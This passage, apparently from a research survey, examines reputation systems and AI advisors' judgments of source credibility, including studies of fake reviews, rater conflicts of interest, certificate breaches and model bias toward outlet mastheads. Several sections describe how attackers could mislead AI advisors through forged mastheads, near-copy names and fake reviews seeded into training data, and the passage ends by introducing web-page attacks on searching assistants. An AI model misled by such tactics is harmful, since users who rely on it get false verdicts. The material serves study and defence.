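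An attack is also easier to notice when many people share an advisor. A shopper may meet a scam only once, while the company running the advisor may see hundreds of questions about the same new shop, followed by complaints. The company can then block the shop for everyone. In the earlier example, if the fake pages reach 500 users a day, the fraudster needs four days to recover the $5,000. If the company blocks the shop after one day, the fraudster is still $3,750 short. A fault in the model's training takes longer to fix, and work can't begin until somebody notices it. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination in hiring, which they think may be easier to find and remove when one algorithm makes all the decisions.

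Hedden and Raghavan also argue that one system can contain several independent judgments. In their simulated job markets, firms that all used the average of many separate estimates hired better candidates than firms that each used their own estimate, and firms sharing a single estimate did worst. An advisor could combine a company register, payment records and customer reports in the same way. They concede that gathering so much separate information may cost too much in practice.

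According to one cited result, when hiring firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one they reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also derives a limit on the loss in such a market and concludes that there is no grave risk to overall welfare. These limits are only modestly reassuring for users of an advisor. Under the first, a market could still lose half its possible value, and both results concern firms choosing how to hire, with no fraudster trying to corrupt the ranking.

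The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system may stop exploring. If an honest new shop gets two bad reviews in its first week, an advisor that always recommends the best-looking option may never send it another customer, and so never get evidence that the reviews were unrepresentative. Separate advisors with separate information might give the shop another chance. This would further harm newcomers, who are already disadvantaged by other people's cheating in Friedman and Resnick's model.

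### Is a good track record enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI's track record is enough to justify the kind of deference that Hardwig defended. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, so a user could rely on an accurate advisor without understanding how it works. Marchal and colleagues accept that an AI system can give justified answers without any grasp of truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. But Marchal and colleagues also want the system to demonstrate its competence and give answers that others can test and refute before people trust it.

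Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that even a very good record is not enough to make something trustworthy. For example, nobody should trust a parachute that opens 99% of the time but comes close to failing on every jump. Similarly, a person who works out the odds can be almost sure that their lottery ticket has lost, but doesn't know it until they read the results. Pritchard thinks generative AI could also easily be wrong, because it can readily invent facts and sources even if most of its answers are true. Trusting it therefore cannot give a person knowledge, although using it with independent checks can.

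It is unclear how easily a source must be able to fail before it counts as untrustworthy, and human experts make mistakes too. But Pritchard's argument is stronger when a fraudster can test a shop on the advisor beforehand. An advisor's 99% accuracy on ordinary shops is very little evidence that it will be right about a shop that somebody has redesigned until it passes.

Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots* (2025), doubts that users can find out how accurate a chatbot has been. Companies alter their models between conversations, and accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question. Readers often judge unfamiliar writers by their reputation or by whether they sound like experts, and a chatbot can sound like an expert on anything. Some of Magnus's examples involve chatbots that could not look anything up. Assistants that search the web and cite pages give users something to check,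 but an accuracy figure for last month's model may not apply to today's.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, focuses more on how deferring to language models affects society. Hila accepts that these models can pass on reliable information, but argues that people who cannot judge a claim themselves must keep assessing its source. Hila predicts that if most people stop doing so, fewer will understand the reasons for their beliefs, and professional and civic judgment will suffer.

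Asking every user to assess the advisor runs into Hardwig's problem that nobody has time to check everything. The models above suggest that a few people checking could be enough. If a scam reaches 2,000 users, 1% of them (20 people) investigate the shop, and each has an independent 50% chance of exposing it, the chance that all 20 miss it is about one in a million. The other 1,980 can then defer fairly safely, as long as the advisor's operator acts on the reports quickly. But the 20 investigations must not all depend on the same evidence. If everyone looks up the company number on the website, a cloned shop that has copied the real retailer's number will pass all 20 checks.

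## Field studies of older rating systems and trust certificates

A few people who check a shop can protect everyone else only if they report what they find. On eBay, many buyers with a bad experience had good reason not to report it.

### Why unhappy eBay buyers kept quiet

Until 2007, the buyer and seller in an eBay sale rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared on the site immediately. A seller who got a negative rating could therefore give the buyer one in return. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) looked for signs of this in about 700,000 sales from seven countries in 2006 and 2007. About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently whether to leave one, both would have done so in 49% of sales, but both did in 64%.

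The order of the ratings suggests retaliation. When the seller rated second, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer rated second. Shared annoyance over a bad sale would not explain why the order mattered so much. When both sides left less-than-positive ratings, the seller rated second more than 85% of the time. Sellers who gave a negative rating typically did so within a day if the buyer had just given them one, and after about three days if the buyer had been positive. Sellers also had a practical motive to retaliate, because eBay would remove ratings that both parties agreed to withdraw, so a seller could retaliate and then offer to withdraw both ratings.

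Many buyers seem to have understood the risk. In more than 70% of the cases where only the buyer complained, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first. Other dissatisfied buyers probably never complained. Of about 743,000 eBay users with at least one rating, 67% had a perfect record and 80.5% were above 99% positive. Yet Dellarocas and Wood, cited by Bolton and colleagues, estimated from the pattern of missing ratings that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of sales. That estimate depends on assumptions about what a missing rating means. But a seller with 98% positive ratings ranked in the bottom fifth of these users, so an AI assistant that treated that figure as a sign of an excellent seller would mislead its user.

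Bolton and colleagues compared two fixes for rating systems. One was blind feedback, in which the site reveals the ratings only after both sides have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. The other kept the existing ratings but let buyers also rate the seller in more detail, in ratings the seller could not trace or answer.

On MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace with blind feedback, 18.7% of buyers' ratings were less than positive, compared with 1.4% on eBay's American site, though slow post or different habits could account for part of the gap. After RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to blind feedback in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings hardly changed. In a small survey of sellers on Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, about 41% of sales received ratings. Removing the chance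 to retaliate can also leave more good sales unrated, because buyers and sellers no longer exchange positive ratings.

The researchers ran a laboratory market to separate these effects. In each of 60 rounds, three buyers bid for a seller's product, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver.

| | Original system | Blind feedback | Detailed seller ratings added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of high quality from a seller with a score of 10** | 50% | 80% | 80% |
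| **Lowest score at which trusting the seller paid** | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| **Change in market efficiency** | – | +16% (not statistically significant) | +27% |

The score, which is the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones, became more informative under both repairs, and honest newcomers needed a shorter record before buyers had reason to trust them. Under blind feedback, a dishonest seller can withhold a rating to delay the buyer's complaint and cheat others in the meantime, a weakness the experiment left out.

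eBay, which Bolton and colleagues advised, introduced the detailed ratings in spring 2007. It showed sellers only averages, and only after ten ratings. The old ratings barely moved in the first ten weeks. A clearer result followed in May 2008, when eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, used the detailed ratings to measure satisfaction before and after. It rose, and sellers did not leave the site any faster, which suggests that the existing sellers had started to behave better.

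### Sellers with nothing left to lose

Even a biased score can give sellers who want to stay in business a reason to treat buyers well. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) used a panel of eBay seller histories and found that a seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 43 ten weeks after the rating, compared with 163 without it.

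Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers may try less hard once their record is no longer clean, though buyers may find it easier to complain after someone else has. Sellers with low reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some were probably exploiting a good reputation they no longer needed, while others may have fallen behind on orders and closed. In both cases the buyer loses out, and the rating comes too late to help.

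Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) are more optimistic in *Learning from Online Ratings*. They combined eBay data with a survey and estimated that after 25 transactions buyers can identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time, even though ratings are biased. So retaliation did not make eBay's scores useless. But knowing how a seller has behaved does little to protect buyers if the seller is about to change, like the one described earlier who cheated ten buyers after 200 good sales.

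A deposit can deter a seller who no longer fears bad ratings. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes "warrants," which are seller deposits that a buyer can claim by showing that the product was not as advertised. If the deposit is larger than the profit from lying, and buyers challenge false claims, lying loses money even in a seller's final week.

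### Reviews for sale

Yelp, a review site for restaurants and other local businesses, lets people post reviews without proving that they were customers. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied more than 310,000 reviews of about 3,600 Boston-area restaurants. They couldn't observe fraud directly, so they used the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of the total, as a proxy for fake ones. The filter makes mistakes, but they found similar patterns among businesses that a Yelp sting operation had caught trying to buy reviews.

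Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious five-star reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. This is expected, because an extra five-star review raises an average more when there are few other reviews or their ratings are low. Chains, which customers already know, had fewer suspicious five-star reviews. Suspicious one-star reviews became more common when a restaurant faced more competition from independent restaurants serving similar food, so some of the fake ones probably came from rivals.

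Checking that a reviewer was a customer makes fraud more expensive. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could post, and TripAdvisor, where anybody could. Small independent hotels, which gain the most from a fake review and lose the least if caught, had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor. Hotels near them had relatively more one- and two-star reviews there. Since real guests should judge a hotel much the same on either site, these differences are good evidence of manipulation.

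Amazon marks reviews by people who bought the product as "verified purchases." Sellers got around this check by asking people in private Facebook groups to buy a product, post a five-star review and claim the price back through PayPal. These reviews got the label because the purchases were real. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed about 1,500 products that sellers promoted in these groups in 2019 and 2020. On an average day, the researchers found 23 active groups, with about 16,000 members each.

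The products' ratings and sales rose while the sellers were buying reviews. After the buying stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, especially for new products. This suggests that many customers had bought products that were worse than the reviews indicated, although honest sellers of good products might also buy reviews to get started. Amazon deleted many of the reviews but took more than 100 days on average, while the hypothetical fraudster in the earlier example needed four days to break even.

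Governments have since acted against this trade. A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans buying and selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones, and allows penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. In Britain, a law in force since April 2025 also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fakes. In 2025, Google and Amazon promised the British competition regulator that they would detect fake reviews and penalize the businesses behind them.

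These promises concern procedures, so they don't show how many fakes remain. A fall in detected fakes would also be hard to interpret, because fraudsters may have become better at hiding them. Enforcement also stops at national borders, and many of the sellers whom He and colleagues followed were in China. The British approach avoids part of that problem by making the site responsible, since the site is easier to find than the seller.

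### When the rated party pays

Outsiders can deceive a rater with fake reviews, but a rater may also have a financial reason to be lenient. TRUSTe sold websites a seal that certified their privacy practices, and it collected no fee from sites that failed its checks. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared TRUSTe-certified sites with other sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of other sites. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only sites with similarly complex businesses.

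A seal benefits a dubious site much more than a famous retailer, so dubious sites have more reason to apply. If the certifier rejects few of them, they will be more common among certified sites than elsewhere, even though the seal does not make any site dishonest. A stricter program run by the Better Business Bureau certified sites that were slightly more trustworthy than average, which suggests that seals can work if the checks are demanding enough.

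Users also took the seal to mean more than it did, since a site can follow its privacy policy and still send spam. TRUSTe did not always do the checking it advertised. In 2014 it settled FTC charges that it had skipped annual reviews of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013.

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Until the early 1970s they mostly sold their ratings to investors, then began charging borrowers instead. S&P switched later than Moody's, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this delay to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After S&P switched in 1974, the gap closed, and S&P raised its ratings most where it stood to earn high fees or the borrower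 was weak.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the same agencies rated securities built from thousands of home loans. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could hire another agency. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of that year's triple-A mortgage securities, according to the US government's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011).

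Payment was only part of the cause. The agencies' models also assumed too little correlation between mortgage defaults, so when house prices fell across the country, losses that the models had treated as nearly independent arrived together. A second agency's opinion was little help because the agencies often relied on similar assumptions and had the same customers. Many investors did not check the securities themselves, and some had to use the ratings because regulations tied what they could hold, or how much capital they needed, to them. In 2010 Congress ordered American regulators to remove such references from their rules, but borrowers still pay the large agencies.

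### One certificate issuer, every website

DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, issued certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. A certificate links a web address to an encryption key, and a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any issuer on its list. If a browser trusts 100 issuers, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, there is a 39% chance that at least one will be breached that year. Adding issuers gives attackers more places to try, and the other issuers cannot outvote a bad one as members of an advisory panel could.

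In the summer of 2011 an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to create at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. Anyone who had the Google certificate and could redirect a person's internet traffic could pose as Gmail and read that person's messages. The security company Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, found signs that this happened to users at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. Few of those users had probably heard of DigiNotar, and Google had never been its customer.

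An outsider caused the breach, but DigiNotar made it worse. It discovered the intrusion in July and canceled the false certificates it could find, but told neither the public nor the browser makers. The attack came to light in late August, when a user in Iran reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had its own list of the keys that Google's sites used, so it could reject a certificate even though DigiNotar had signed it. Because of that independent check, users of other browsers also learned of the failure. The browser makers then removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

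The lasting fix was certificate transparency, a system of public logs that Google engineers proposed after the breach. An issuer submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed receipt. Chrome has required receipts for all newly issued certificates since 2018, and Apple's Safari introduced a similar requirement that year. The logs publish short mathematical fingerprints of their contents, so outsiders can detect when an operator removes or alters an old entry. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

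In 2015 Google discovered through public logs that staff at Symantec, then one of the largest certificate issuers, had created test certificates for Google's addresses without permission. Further investigation uncovered wider problems, and by late 2018 Chrome had stopped accepting Symantec's certificates.

But a public log reveals a false certificate only if someone checks it. In 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian issuer, had created twelve unauthorized certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses, the first in February 2024. The certificates had been in the public logs, and Cloudflare had missed them.

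Certificates also cover less than many shoppers think. Someone who clones a shoe shop's website can get a valid certificate for the clone's own address, because the certificate verifies only the address, not whether the shop delivers what it sells.

### Pressure on the rater

NewsGuard scores news sites on criteria such as whether they verify information, correct errors and disclose their ownership, and advertisers use the scores to decide where to place ads. In May 2025 the FTC demanded records of its ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages and went to court in February 2026, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*.

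The lawsuit also concerns NewsGuard's customers. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) approved a $13.5 billion merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political or ideological viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asks it to. NewsGuard argues that the condition effectively bars Omnicom from using its ratings, and that the FTC is punishing NewsGuard for its journalism. NewsGuard's complaint (2026) cites remarks by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson about using the agency's "coercive power" to make online publishers obey.

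The FTC presents the matter as a competition case. Foretek (2026) reports in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the agency argued NewsGuard could not show retaliation and had misrepresented Ferguson's remarks. In a separate complaint against the advertising groups Dentsu, Publicis and WPP, the FTC alleged that agencies had agreed on common standards through their trade associations, so that sites with supposed misinformation risked becoming ineligible for any advertising. Whatever the FTC's motives, the concern is legitimate, because if every agency relies on the same ratings, one unfair score can cut a site off from most of its income.

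Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settled in April 2026 on terms much like Omnicom's, and the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlements had resolved the issues behind it. A district judge then refused to block the Omnicom condition while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and at the hearing on October 6, 2026, the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered. The condition was still in force then, and no court had decided whether the FTC had retaliated. In a related dispute, courts blocked a similar FTC demand to the media watchdog Media Matters.

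Raters can expect complaints from all sides. The left-leaning site Consortium News also sued NewsGuard over a low rating, and a federal judge dismissed the case in March 2025. NewsGuard answered the charge of bias against conservatives by telling the FTC that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC. A few chosen comparisons cannot show that the ratings are fair overall, but because NewsGuard publishes its criteria, critics can at least check how it applied them to particular sites. The financial pressure affects even accurate raters, which could lose customers or decide that rating certain sites is not worth the trouble.

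### Where the comparison with AI advisors breaks down

An AI advisor that reads eBay profiles, Amazon reviews or trust seals inherits their faults. It cannot tell from a review's wording that the seller refunded the reviewer, and it might treat a seal as a mark of honesty. But unlike the shoppers in these studies, it can compare hundreds of reviews with other records in seconds.

Researchers could expose most of these failures because the ratings were public and stayed online for years. Edelman could list the sites with a seal, and Luca and Zervas could read even the reviews that Yelp had filtered out. An AI advisor's verdicts appear in private conversations and may change with the user's wording or stored memory. A public log of these verdicts, like those used for certificate transparency, would raise privacy problems, and a shop owner could not simply search it for false statements as Google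 searched for false certificates. Operators could more easily publish lists of the shops they block or the sites they treat as authoritative. This would also make it easier to notice if a government or large customer had pressed them to change a list.

The incentives also differ. TRUSTe and the credit agencies were paid by the parties they judged, whereas subscribers to an AI assistant pay for its advice. Advertising in assistants could bring back some of that conflict of interest. An operator may also favor its own products or business partners even when no one pays it for a particular verdict.

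The DigiNotar case ended quickly because browser makers controlled which certificate issuers their browsers trusted. Once they removed DigiNotar from their lists, its certificates stopped working, even for people who had never heard of the breach. AI advisors have no equivalent gatekeeper, so if an operator is slow to correct a bad advisor, each user has to find out about the problem and decide to stop relying on the advisor.

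## Tests of how AI models rate the credibility of sources

Researchers have mostly used news sites to test how often AI models misjudge sources when nobody is trying to fool the models, because professional raters have already scored thousands of these sites. They usually give a model a site's web address, ask how credible the site is, and compare the answer with a rating from NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that grades outlets on political bias and factual reporting.

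*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) is an early large test. Its 2025 version covers nine models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since released newer models. The models received only the addresses of 7,523 sites and rated each one from 0 to 1, or answered −1 if they had no information about it. The study compared these ratings with expert scores that combine six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's.

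Yang and Menczer measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' average correlation with the experts was only moderate, at 0.50. The older GPT-3.5 did equally well, and larger models were not consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

The models agreed much more with each other than with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.79. If two models each had a correlation of 0.50 with the experts and nothing else in common, their correlation with each other would be about 0.25. After allowing for the experts' ratings, the models have a correlation of about 0.72, so by the formula for correlated advisors, nine of them count as roughly 1.3 independent models. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarize descriptions of each outlet in their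 training data, much of which they share. They warn that someone could exploit this by publishing fake reviews of news sites for developers to collect as training data.

### What agreement with experts proves

A model's ratings can differ from the experts' and still be correct. NewsGuard grades an outlet's general practices rather than each story, so a site's score doesn't establish whether a particular story is true. The six sets of ratings agree closely, but raters who use similar criteria may miss the same problems. *Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) uses MBFC as a benchmark but describes its ratings as contested and centered on the English-speaking world. NewsGuard is in a dispute with the FTC over its ratings.

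High agreement with existing ratings can also be misleading. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, none of them current, on 47 American and German outlets. The models' ratings correlated with MBFC's at 0.80 to 0.93, far above Yang and Menczer's 0.50. But most of the outlets were familiar, and the models may have learned the ratings during training. GPT-OSS named MBFC or another rating organization in 1.8% of its explanations and Llama did so in 0.04%, but a model can repeat a rating without naming its source, so these figures don't show how much of the agreement comes from memorized ratings.

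Repeating an accurate rating does no harm to someone who asks about an outlet on the list. But it adds no independent evidence, so a reader who consults MBFC and then an advisor that has memorized MBFC has checked only one source. It is also weak evidence of how the advisor would judge a site that no expert has rated.

### Political lean

Yang and Menczer tested for political bias by subtracting the expert rating from each model's rating and comparing the results for left- and right-leaning American sites. They classified the sites by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. All of the nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini rated left-leaning sites more generously. When the researchers told the models to answer as a Republican, all nine favored right-leaning sites. An assistant that learns its user's politics from stored memory might therefore rate the same newspaper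 differently for different users, though the study did not test this.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that models' apparent tendency to side with Democrats may come partly from following expert ratings rather than from political bias. For American outlets, MBFC's credibility ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with Democrats' opinions and 0.77 with independents', but −0.47 with Republicans', which was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

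That can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and Menczer measured how far the models' ratings differed from the experts'. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, found a similar tilt using another method. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than others. The researchers suspect that extremist language and misinformation often appear together in training data, so models may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites.

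### Similar verdicts, different reasons

Loru and colleagues mainly wanted to know how models reach their verdicts. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language news homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Their developers have since released newer models.

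The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable, depending on the model. They did worse on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third of them. The models often matched more than 90% of MBFC's "low" and "high" credibility ratings, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the "medium" outlets unreliable.

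NewsGuard had rated almost half of the test sites unreliable. False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where that share would be lower. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 sites people ask about are unreliable. A model that flags 95% of those and 32% of the reliable ones will give 383 warnings, 288 of them wrong.

Loru and colleagues argue that a model can match experts' ratings without evaluating sources in anything like the way experts do. Their best evidence is that the models did almost as well with only a site's web address as with its homepage. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and mistaken labels, Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with only the address, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models' explanations also linked unreliable outlets with words such as "trump," "biden" and "deep state," although reliable outlets cover politicians too.

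The researchers then had 50 volunteers and a group of AI agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same procedure. Each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On 27 Italian outlets, the volunteers' verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. Gemini identified every unreliable outlet but rejected 77% of those the volunteers considered reliable. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, Gemini gave weight to whether a site disclosed its owners, which volunteers often ranked last. The volunteers paid more attention to tone and writing style.

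Loru and colleagues warn of "epistemia," the illusion of knowledge that arises when a plausible answer replaces verification. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and claims that language models complete patterns and do not form beliefs.

The evidence for such a deep difference is suggestive at best. A model's explanation may not reveal how it reached its verdict, and the experiment did not measure how the volunteers reasoned. Gemini's use of ownership as a criterion is also closer to professional practice than the volunteers' use of style. Nor is judging a source by reputation unique to AI, since Hardwig's layperson has to do much the same. The process clearly matters, though, when a page is judged by a reputation that belongs to someone else.

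### Changing only the masthead

In July 2026, Liao and Cao tested vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six neutral news articles and changed only the masthead, the outlet's name at the top of the page. They asked the models whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and measured how strongly each model favored "yes" over "no."

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave "yes" a probability of about 99.8% when shown the New York Times masthead and about 1% when shown that of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. Its ranking of all eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with MBFC's, though that figure is very uncertain with so few outlets. The model also overrated the Daily Mail, a British tabloid that MBFC rates low. Logos produced a similar ranking even when the researchers hid the outlets' names.

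In a second experiment, the researchers wrote two versions of each article, both with the same facts. One named its sources and cited public records, while the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational language. The table shows the model's average scores converted to the probability of a "yes."

| | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted outlet's masthead** | 99% | 83% |
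| **Distrusted outlet's masthead** | 27% | 1% |

Better sourcing helped both groups of outlets by a similar amount on the model's internal scale, but the masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as sourcing did. The model could still distinguish articles by their sourcing. When asked whether an article cited specific sources, it gave answers that depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead.

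The researchers asked about the source, not the article, so this result doesn't necessarily show a failure to weigh evidence. A sensible reader might still call the New York Times credible after seeing one sloppy story. The result is more worrying if an advisor uses the same judgment to decide whether to believe the story, or if the New York Times never published it.

Swapping the masthead shows that it affects the verdict, because nothing else on the page changed. Liao and Cao also wanted to find where in the model this happens. A simple statistical test could distinguish trusted from distrusted outlets at every layer, including the first, but the test may only have picked up the outlets' names. They therefore used activation patching, which tests whether the model uses the information at a given layer to reach its verdict. They ran the model on two screenshots that differed only in the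 masthead, copied the internal state at one layer from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second verdict moved toward the first.

Copying had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of the model's 28 layers, and began to change the verdict at layer 19. InternVL3-8B, from another model family, showed the same change at about the same relative depth. The researchers then identified a pattern of internal activity that tracked an outlet's standing and adjusted it directly. For a poorly sourced article under a trusted masthead, this lowered the probability of "yes" from 83% to 32% with the screenshot unchanged. The same adjustment also shifted verdicts on seven other outlets, so the pattern was not specific to the eight used to find it.

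A publication's masthead outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models tested, and a bare web address did so in four. A reporter's byline or an authority quoted in the text did not outweigh the evidence in any of them, although attackers also use forged authority against assistants that search the web. All seven were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

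A screenshot doesn't prove who published an article. A forger can put a weak story under a trusted masthead to benefit from the outlet's reputation, or put a sound report under a distrusted one to discredit it. A web browser can confirm which address a page came from, but a model reading only an image can't. The experiments used real outlets' names, so they don't show how well a near-copy of a name would work. Khan and colleagues found that models treat similar names and addresses alike, which suggests that a near-copy might work too.

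A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. Khan and colleagues found that similar instructions mostly failed, so an operator would need to test the instruction on its own model and task.

### Checking the claim itself

Reputation would matter less if advisors could check claims for themselves. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models in November 2025, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1. All four developers have newer models now. The models had to predict how the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated each of about 6,100 political claims on its six-label scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire." The researchers scored them from 0 to 1, weighting each label equally, so random guessing would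 earn about 0.17 at best.

Standard models, working from memory, scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did little better. Those that improved gained an average of 0.06, and the Gemini version did slightly worse. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but it lowered the scores of the Gemini models, which hardly ever cited a page. The test is demanding because it has six labels and gives no credit for a close answer, such as "Half true" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly true".

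Models improved most reliably when they were given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, software searched a curated collection and gave the model the most similar summaries. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. Even the GPT models that could already search the web gained another 0.16 to 0.24.

But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six most similar 98% of the time, so the models could often succeed by finding the matching claim and copying its label. Even without the summaries, GPT models with web search could take the same shortcut, since about 45% of their answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim. The experiment shows that models can use a good source once somebody has chosen it for them, but not how well they would judge a claim that nobody has checked. A curated collection also concentrates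 risk, as EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers do, because a mistake in it could mislead every advisor that uses it.

The GPT models mostly cited fact-checking sites, news outlets and government websites. These sources generally had high NewsGuard scores and leaned left, even when DeVerna and colleagues left PolitiFact out of the count. The researchers measured a site's leaning by the politics of the Twitter users who shared it, so this measure describes the site's audience and not necessarily its reporting. They could not tell whether the lean came from the models, from the search system or from a real relationship between accuracy and political leaning.

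### Sources that the tests miss

None of these studies tested how models judge shops or individual experts. Even for news, the usual test includes only sites that experts have already rated. That excludes most new and obscure sites, which users have the fewest other ways to check.

In Yang and Menczer's test, only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models, and the models were less likely to rate unpopular sites. Among models from the same company, larger ones declined more often, while smaller ones misidentified sites more often. Five of the nine, for example, confused aldf.com, which belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation, with the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is the safer response, but an assistant that finds an unfamiliar page in a search still has to decide whether to use it.

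There is little evidence from other languages. Wenzel Neves and colleagues found that the models matched MBFC at least as well for the 20 German outlets in their study as for the American ones. However, MBFC designed its political scale mainly for the United States, and GPT-OSS gave usable answers to 89.0% of German prompts, compared with 93.6% of English ones. Liao and Cao got nearly the same ranking of outlets after translating the articles into Chinese and Spanish, but the outlets named were still British and American. Neither result shows how an AI advisor would judge a local paper that few people have written about in any language.

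Sources also change. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, tried to judge outlets by what they had published, without telling the model their names. They used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta has since replaced, to check articles from 300 outlets against Google search results. They then gave each article a weight of

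1 / (year of the outlet's latest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from two years before counts a third. With these weights, the system correctly predicted MBFC's factual rating for 95% of outlets, compared with 90% when every article counted equally. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) describes an older method that asks a model questions based on MBFC's criteria. Eldifrawi and colleagues' adaptation of this method was right for 85% of outlets. Most of its errors involved 30 new sites, probably because the method relied on what the model already knew.

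Reading the articles therefore seems to help when an outlet has no reputation. But the test measured how well the system matched an outlet's MBFC rating, not how soon it would detect a change. The system also gives articles from January and December of the same year equal weight. If someone buys a respected news site in November and fills it with invented stories, ten months of honest articles will still count in full.

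## Laboratory attacks on assistants that search the web

A model that rates familiar news sites accurately can still make mistakes when someone writes a page to mislead it. Researchers study this by changing the pages an assistant reads and measuring the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the assistant endorses what the attacker wanted.

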